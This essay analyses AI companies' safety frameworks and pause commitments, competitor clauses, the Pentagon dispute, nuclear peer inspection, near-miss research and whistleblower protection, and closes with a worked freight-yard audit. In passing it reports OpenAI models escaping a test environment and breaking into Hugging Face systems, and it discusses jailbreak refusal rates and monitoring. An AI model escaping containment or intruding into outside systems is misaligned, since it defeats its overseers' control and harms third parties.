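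Karnofsky thinks this worked when the target was difficult but within reach. Blocking *jailbreaks*, the prompts people use to get around a model's safeguards, required help from teams across Anthropic that had other priorities, and he doubts they would have done it without the policy. But Anthropic could probably have met the higher levels in time only by stopping development, perhaps for years, which he thought would be a mistake. Its staff therefore had a reason to decide that a model had not crossed the threshold, or to define the safeguards loosely enough to meet easily.

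Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. Some said employees had repeatedly told them that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course, and people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it becomes expensive has not committed to anything. They also questioned the idea of staying ahead of careless developers, since a company that speeds up to match them is no longer being careful. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policy to change drastically and had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

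The critics have the stronger argument about what people were led to believe. The promise is a clear case of time inconsistency, because it helped Anthropic recruit staff and win trust before the company had to sacrifice anything to keep it. Karnofsky is more persuasive about incentives. If reaching a threshold would require such large sacrifices that nobody will admit to reaching it, the threshold can make a company's risk assessments less honest.

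Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favorably. They preferred that Anthropic drop its promise and explain why, rather than keep the promise and either actually pause or use the exit. Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise it could keep, such as a delay of up to three months whenever safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund suggest a few modest commitments, including minimum spending on the safety goals and board approval before the company releases its most capable models.

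### Competitor clauses

A *competitor clause* lets a company relax its safety threshold if rivals proceed without similar safeguards. Anthropic's footnote was one, and in April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added one to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

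Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month had a similar effect because its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an ability that rival models already offered might not count.

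The argument for these clauses is that keeping a promise can send business to a more dangerous competitor. Suppose a second freight yard runs as many truck-hours as the first but removes its spotters. Its injury rate doubles, to four serious injuries a year compared with the first yard's two. If the first yard keeps its spotters and loses half its traffic to the cheaper rival, the two yards together have seven injuries a year. If it removes them too, they have eight. Even if the first yard kept its spotters and lost all its traffic, the total would only reach eight, so with these figures matching the rival never reduces injuries.

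The answer changes if the rival is much more reckless. Suppose the rival's injury rate is twice what the first yard's would be without spotters, so the rival has eight injuries a year. If the first yard drops its spotters to match, the total is 12. If it keeps them and loses over a third of its traffic as a result, the total is more than 12. So a competitor clause can be justified, but the company has to show that the rival is a good deal more dangerous than the company would be if it matched the rival, and that it would lose a lot of business by waiting. Anthropic relies mainly on a different argument, that a careful company can do important safety research and influence others only while it is near the front of the field. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily test it, and it could justify keeping up with almost any competitor.

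The clauses become more dangerous when everybody has one. With 12 companies, each has 11 rivals to watch. If there is a 20 percent chance that any particular rival lacks comparable safeguards, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8¹¹ = 0.914, or about 91%.

The other companies can therefore all use the least careful one to justify relaxing their own thresholds. They may also misjudge how careful it is, since they cannot see most of its safeguards.

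OpenAI's condition about overall risk limits how much risk a single release can add, but not the total added by a series. If each company considers a 10 percent increase too small to be meaningful, and measures it from the level of risk after the previous release, seven such increases would nearly double the risk (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). NASA's reviews of the shuttle's O-rings went wrong in much the same way.

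A company's starting point also matters. Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none. Williams and Freund point out that under version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds more if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every company followed the old policy, all would keep strong safeguards until one weakened its own. Under the new policy, they could all keep weak safeguards while each waited for another to strengthen its own, even if they all preferred stronger ones.

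In Version 3.0, Anthropic does promise a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. One company's improvement could then spread to others. More companies should make the same promise, although the cost condition makes it easy to avoid.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries where risk management is well established. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would stop development.

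The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people cannot control.

Both assessments came out before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so AI companies' policies were weak overall even when Anthropic's was stricter. Neither assessment can establish how a company will behave when keeping to a threshold becomes expensive. A company may stop even if its framework is vague, or quickly rewrite a precise framework instead of stopping.

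### Refusing the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, although the Pentagon was by then demanding that its suppliers accept any lawful use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, so the weapons restriction was a safety threshold in the ordinary sense. The objection to surveillance concerned people's rights and would apply even to a perfectly reliable model.

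Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defense contractors. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of those two companies urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

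In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. As of mid-November the appeals court's ruling stood, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

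The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A military customer has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change a product during a war. But a supplier that gives up all control after the sale cannot enforce a safety threshold.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can hold a threshold at considerable cost. The refusal probably did little to keep unreliable models out of weapons, because the Pentagon could buy from another company.

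### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had not been involved in the break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at that level, and that it had never before paused AI development over safety.

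OpenAI's own documents confirm the pause and show that it was partial. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks OpenAI stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, reports that OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI also confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

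The pause was expensive, though OpenAI gave no dollar figure. The company had to rebuild the isolated environments in which its models run code, and many Astra workloads stayed on hold until they met the new standard. It estimated that the new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

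The work seems to have improved the model. In simulated tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. If there were 100 such tests, the rule of three would put Astra's true rate below 3 percent. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other safeguards would still need to stop the remaining requests, about one in 12.

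OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. It was also rewriting the framework while the critical threshold was binding for the first time, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. It had legitimate reasons, since most of the framework dated from 2023 and the Hugging Face incident had shown that a model can do damage before its release. But outsiders would struggle to tell which changes came from new knowledge and which from impatience.

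OpenAI did all this without waiting for its main rival, Anthropic, which had concluded days earlier in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Competition for staff can therefore help a company hold a threshold. But it did not push OpenAI very far, since the large run resumed within weeks.

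### Anthropic's delay

Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on November 30 Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks. Amodei said the *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers for misuse, did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

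Anthropic paused a release nine months after dropping its promise to pause. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be careful without a rigid commitment. It also casts some doubt on his prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own, although six weeks is much shorter than the years he had in mind.

Customers and rivals still have little to rely on. "Satisfied" is no easier to check than "confident," and Anthropic could have released the model on November 30 without breaking its policy.

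### Laws about published frameworks

A law could give every company the same threshold, so none would lose business by keeping to it. The laws passed so far mostly require companies to write their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Under the European Union's code of practice for advanced models, a developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, using criteria that the developer largely sets.

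These laws improve on voluntary promises by making them legal duties, but they also make ambitious promises riskier for the companies that make them. A developer can break the law by failing to pause if it pledged to do so, but probably not if it pledged only to consider the risks. Anthropic now meets its legal obligations partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a court may not be able to enforce every commitment in its better-known policy.

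The penalties are small, too. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and even the smallest of them takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. The penalty would probably deter a company that feared the publicity, but not one that only compared costs.

Consumer-protection law covers some of what these statutes miss. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a false safety claim can be deceptive whether or not a framework law applies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. A subpoena only demands evidence, and the agency may find no violation. If it brings a case, the companies will have to take more care that their safety claims are true, but their lawyers may also advise them to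 make fewer claims. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would prevent them from escaping that way.

### Proposals to slow down together

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but would lose too much by doing so alone. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz noted with approval in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

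The first government response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such a shared promise might reassure each company about the others' intentions, but it gives nobody a way to stop a company that changes its mind.

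In early September, *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), called for international coordination. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a stricter standard, under which developers would have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this evidence would amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior that engineers did not predict.

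Amodei's proposal is the most detailed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators from outside, working inside each company with the access of an employee
- a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without restraint
- a way to pace the development of frontier models

Johnson reported that Amodei was open to two ways of slowing development. The government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and release of new models until suitable safeguards exist. Amodei preferred the second because it rewards companies for building safeguards. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, since an inspector can measure electricity and count chips, but it would slow careful and careless companies equally. A rule based on safeguards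 requires someone to judge them, and Anthropic found that its own tests were often inconclusive.

Anthropic has started to carry out parts of this plan alone. Staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company, and it will try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. Amodei calls the strategy behind such steps a "Race to the Top," in which good practices help one company attract staff and customers until the others copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He considers even the best practices in this race woefully inadequate. Both effects are probably real, since OpenAI followed Anthropic within months both with its 2023 policy and with its models.

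Amodei also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. These positions are costly for a company, but they are easier to take in an essay than in a negotiation over a particular bill, so Anthropic's lobbying will be better evidence of what it will accept.

### Mutual inspection in nuclear power

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the owners of other US nuclear plants realized that the public would blame all of them for one owner's mistakes. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check the safety of one another's plants.

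INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other power companies, who watch the operators at work for a couple of weeks and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grade from the public but shares it with the heads of the other companies, who meet every year. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that executives hated being embarrassed in front of these colleagues. The industry's mutual insurer also requires membership and charges more for badly rated plants.

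INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the regulator. Companies listened to their peers partly because the commission could close their plants.

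Safety at US plants improved greatly in the years that followed, but the commission had also tightened its own rules, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

AI companies are now harmed, to some extent, by each other's safety failures. After models from several of them broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, public anger was not confined to one company. But AI companies lack two conditions that helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American power companies in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so a plant manager could show a visiting engineer everything without losing a customer. The companies could also usually recover the cost of safety improvements through the rates they charged. An OpenAI engineer could not inspect Anthropic's training methods under those conditions. Neutral evaluators, such as METR, would have to do the inspections, and a common insurer or a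 regulator would have to act on their grades.

Evaluators with access to several companies could also fix the competitor clauses. Each company now decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, even though it can't see most of them and saves money by concluding that they aren't. If the evaluators decided instead, a company could relax its threshold only after they confirmed that the rival had gone ahead without comparable safeguards. The evaluators would have seen both companies' safeguards and would gain nothing from either answer.

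## Checking whether a commitment will hold

Neutral evaluators could judge AI companies' safeguards better than rivals can, but they would still need guidance on what to look for. So would a union asked to accept driverless trucks, or a regulator reading a company's safety plan. All of them have to judge the commitment before deployment, when nothing has gone wrong and the company probably means what it says. Six checks are worth making, and the first four need little more than documents.

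1. Find a result in the text that would count as failing.
2. List everyone who can relax the threshold.
3. Work out what a month of delay costs and whose budget it comes from.
4. Look for a launch date that somebody has already promised.
5. Count the exceptions that people have requested, received and been refused.
6. Ask the staff who would be first to know about a missed threshold.

A useful first check is to invent a bad result before any real ones come in and ask the company's managers in writing what the company would do. If two managers give different answers, they do not share a threshold, even if the document states one.

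The second check should cover all four forms of override, since different people may control each. Boeing could not waive the FAA's rules for the 737 MAX, but its own rating of an MCAS failure determined which rules applied. An evaluator should ask who can grant a waiver, who can edit the threshold, who declares it met and who decides which systems it covers. If any of those people is also responsible for profit or a deadline, the commitment depends on that person's restraint.

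When managers refuse a delay, they sometimes reveal who it would hurt. In 2018, work groups at the Boeing plant that assembled the MAX asked about stopping the line to finish a growing number of incomplete aircraft. Their managers said a pause was impossible because of its effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price, according to press accounts that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected. The plant was about 26,600 tasks behind schedule on August 30 and about 31,000 behind a week later. An evaluator can ask for figures like these, because a backlog that grows while the production target stays the same is a fairly direct measure of production pressure.

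What an organization did the last time its deadline conflicted with the evidence is a better guide to whether a commitment will hold than the fact that it has set a date. President Bush's deadline for missile defense held, and crews installed interceptors that the Pentagon had barely tested. But Rio Tinto missed its date for driverless trains by about three years, and Aurora postponed its trucks to finish a safety case.

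A short run of approved exceptions is weak evidence that an office approves every request. If requests are unrelated, an office that refuses a quarter of them would still approve six in a row about 18 percent of the time, but twenty in a row only 0.3 percent of the time. A record with no exceptions may mean that nobody needed one, or that people have found a way around asking.

These signs, like the accounts of drift and normalization, come mostly from cases that went wrong. The checks are therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating how likely a commitment is to fail.

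### Near misses that feel like successes

Managers can also misjudge their own safety record by treating near misses, where luck prevents a failure, as successes instead of warnings. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure, even though luck had made the difference between the near miss and the failure.

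In their second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested choices by having participants plan the daily operations of a Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. The students who took part received payoffs. In one experiment, everyone got the same failure data, but one group's instructions omitted the final paragraph, which described earlier near misses. Participants who read about the near misses chose the riskier option more often.

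Such a choice could be reasonable, since surviving several close calls can be evidence that a system is tougher than people thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their participants seemed to feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If managers behave the same way, asking them for a probability will not reveal the change, because they may give the same figure as last year and still be willing to take more risk.

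The effect also appears outside spaceflight. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that information about past near misses could make people take fewer precautions. The studies included both professional risk experts and the general public, according to Newswise.

Other evidence is less clear. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near losses changed the supply of and demand for insurance when people were uncertain about what others would do, but did not change individuals' own evaluations. All of these studies are also experiments on short decisions. A safety threshold may be in force for years, with engineers and lawyers reviewing it, so we cannot infer from them how large the effect is inside a company.

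The wording of a near-miss report may matter as much as the event. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes near misses that people read as proof of resilience, which encourage risk, from those they read as disasters that almost happened, which encourage precaution. In the freight yard, "spotter stopped truck, no injury" and "truck did not detect a loader six feet away" could describe the same event. An evaluator should read the last ten or twenty reports and check whether they say what would have happened without the spotter.

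### What staff surveys can tell an outsider

Employees often see a problem long before outsiders do, as three engineers at BART did. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX plant, wrote to the head of the 737 program that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading people to get around procedures. He recommended stopping the line temporarily. It took him more than five weeks to get a meeting. Pierson told Congress that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, the program head replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization."

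Boeing kept increasing production. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to every member of the board, which never replied. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, so his warnings did not predict the failure of MCAS. But his case shows that a senior employee could report a safety concern through every available channel without slowing production. An evaluator can check whether a company acts on such concerns by asking when somebody last stopped work for safety reasons and what happened to that person afterward.

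Surveys reach more people than interviews, but it is easy to read too much into them. More than 520 people took part in Boeing's November 2016 survey of the employees who made safety findings for the FAA. Of these, 39 percent, or about 200 people, reported undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. In their comments, employees mentioned workload, schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing and the FAA at once.

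Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, so roughly two-thirds did not answer. The true share who felt pressure could be anywhere from about 14 percent, if none of the others did, to 79 percent, if all of them did. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey and frightened people less likely, and we don't know which effect was larger. "Undue" is also a matter of judgment, since one engineer may use the word for an ordinary deadline that another would not mention.

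Even the low figure should have worried Boeing, because the arrangement depended on these people being free to say no. When Congress asked about the survey, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg pointed out that 97 percent of employees understood how to report undue pressure. That does not answer the question, since people can know a procedure and still be afraid to use it.

After the 737 MAX crashes, a contractor surveyed the FAA's safety staff, and many who worked on aircraft certification thought their leaders cared too much about industry's business goals. The survey relies on self-report, and staff who lose an argument may blame industry influence when their managers simply disagreed with them. But its results are consistent with the documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their specialists on the MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection.

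The broadest evidence on Boeing comes from an expert panel that Congress ordered in the 2020 certification law. It reported in February 2024, after reviewing more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducting seven surveys and more than 250 interviews. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and some employees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. Boeing had reorganized how it managed its FAA representatives, which made retaliation against them harder, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

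The panel's combination of methods was better than any single survey because the panel could use documents to confirm that a reporting system existed and interviews to find out whether people trusted it. The panel still could not count how often anyone had retaliated. An evaluator with less time can get more from a survey by asking about events instead of feelings. For example, an evaluator can check answers to "How many times last month did you watch two trucks at once?" against the shift records.

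### Protecting people who report a missed threshold

Fear of retaliation makes interviews much less informative. Suppose one employee in ten knows that the company has missed a safety condition. If all of them would say so when asked, an evaluator who interviews 29 people at random has a 95 percent chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). If half of them would keep quiet, the evaluator needs 59 interviews for the same chance. If all of them would keep quiet, no number of interviews is enough, and the results look the same as those from a company with no problem.

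A few protections seem especially useful:

- a way to report that bypasses the manager responsible for the schedule
- a written list of outsiders whom staff may speak to, and what they may share
- a deadline by which somebody must answer the report
- decisions about pay and dismissal that the project's managers do not control

Some whistleblowers have legal protection. The 2020 certification law extended it to aircraft manufacturers' employees. California's SB 53 protects certain AI safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators, even though they often know more about a company's models than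 other outsiders do.

That gap may matter in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public in October 2026. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). On October 9 it described a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

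The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure advanced models can still be monitored, and the researchers' open letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

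Neither account establishes that OpenAI retaliated. A company can have good reasons to restrict information even from a trusted evaluator, since details of a security breach could help the next attacker. An employee whose job is to talk to METR could still share too much. The researchers' public account, as Chan reported it, did not describe a particular safety threshold that OpenAI had missed and concealed. But OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled or which rule they had broken, so outsiders cannot check its explanation either.

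The effect of the dismissals on other employees does not depend on which side is right about them. The three wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals may have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Staff who don't know what was forbidden will probably avoid saying some things that are allowed. An evaluator who hears fewer complaints from OpenAI next year should not take that as evidence of fewer problems. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing what its staff may tell an evaluator, and by letting METR say whether it had received any information not covered by its agreement with OpenAI.

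Evaluators rely on candid staff more than they would like. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but this is not yet feasible. Until then, evaluators may have no way to discover that the official account is wrong unless an employee contradicts it.

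Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records, interview staff, and disclose their own financial ties to the company. Their suggestion that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them change would be useful in any industry. For example, a favorable report on a company's safety culture should probably lapse if the company fires three of its safety researchers.

### Auditing the freight yard at month six

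Suppose the union sends an auditor to the freight yard six months into the 18-month trial. The trucks have run 100,000 clean hours, and keeping the spotters for the remaining 12 months will cost another $6 million. The operations director, who both sets the yard's budget and declares when the threshold is met, is ready to declare it met now.

The text passes the first check, because it requires 95 percent confidence that injuries will not rise. The second and third checks both lead to the director. On the evidence, he is not being absurd, but he is early. At the old injury rate the yard would expect one failure in 100,000 hours, so the chance of a clean record this long is

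e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

If the yard without spotters were twice as dangerous, the chance would be

e⁻² ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

If the auditor had initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, the clean record would leave a 27 percent chance that the yard is twice as dangerous. Under the pledge's test, the firm can be only 63 percent confident (1 − e⁻¹) that the injury rate has not risen.

The auditor should also check that the hours were free of dangerous stops. Suppose the spotters stopped trucks 400 times in six months, and the director's staff judged every stop harmless. If an outside engineer reviewed 60 of the stops at random and found nothing wrong, as many as 18 of the 400 could still be dangerous. A single dangerous stop would extend the trial, so someone independent has to review all 400.

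The director's incentives threaten the commitment more than the evidence does. Removing the spotters now would save the firm $6 million over the year, against an expected cost of about $540,000 from a 27 percent chance of two extra injuries at $1 million each. He would have the strongest reason to override the threshold just after learning that the trucks were less safe than he thought, because one dangerous stop would lengthen the trial from 18 months to about 28 and raise the remaining cost of the spotters from $6 million to about $11 million.

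The auditor can then ask which changes to the rules would lead the director to wait.

| Change | What happens at month six |
|---|---|
| The firm sends the trial results to the union every month | He still gains by removing the spotters, but the union can object sooner |
| Each serious injury costs the firm $3 million instead of $1 million | He removes them: the expected cost is $1.6 million, against a saving of $6 million |
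| The saving goes to headquarters, but he still decides | He has less to gain, but his superiors still want the $6 million |
| The firm pays $500,000 into a fund for injured workers for each month it goes without spotters before passing the test | He waits, because removing them early saves nothing |
| An independent safety engineer must certify 95% confidence | He has to wait, because the record supports only 63% |

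Higher liability has surprisingly little effect. At a 27 percent chance of doubling, an injury would have to cost the firm about $11 million before waiting became the cheaper choice. The monthly payment works better because it does not depend on what the director believes about the trucks. A large one-time fine could also work, but the firm would have to set it high enough to cover a trial lengthened by bad results, whereas the monthly payment adjusts automatically to the trial's length.

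Both changes that make the director wait have weaknesses. The payment works only if somebody notices that the spotters are gone. If the union would detect only half of the months without them, the payment would have to be $1 million a month. The engineer's signature offers little protection if the director can replace her. And if the trucks are safer than the old arrangement, either rule makes the firm spend $6 million to prove it. The union could reduce that cost by accepting 95 percent confidence that injuries have not doubled, which would take three more clean months and $1.5 million. At month six it should ask for the engineer's signature in return, because a looser test is easier to trust when the director doesn't decide whether the yard has passed.
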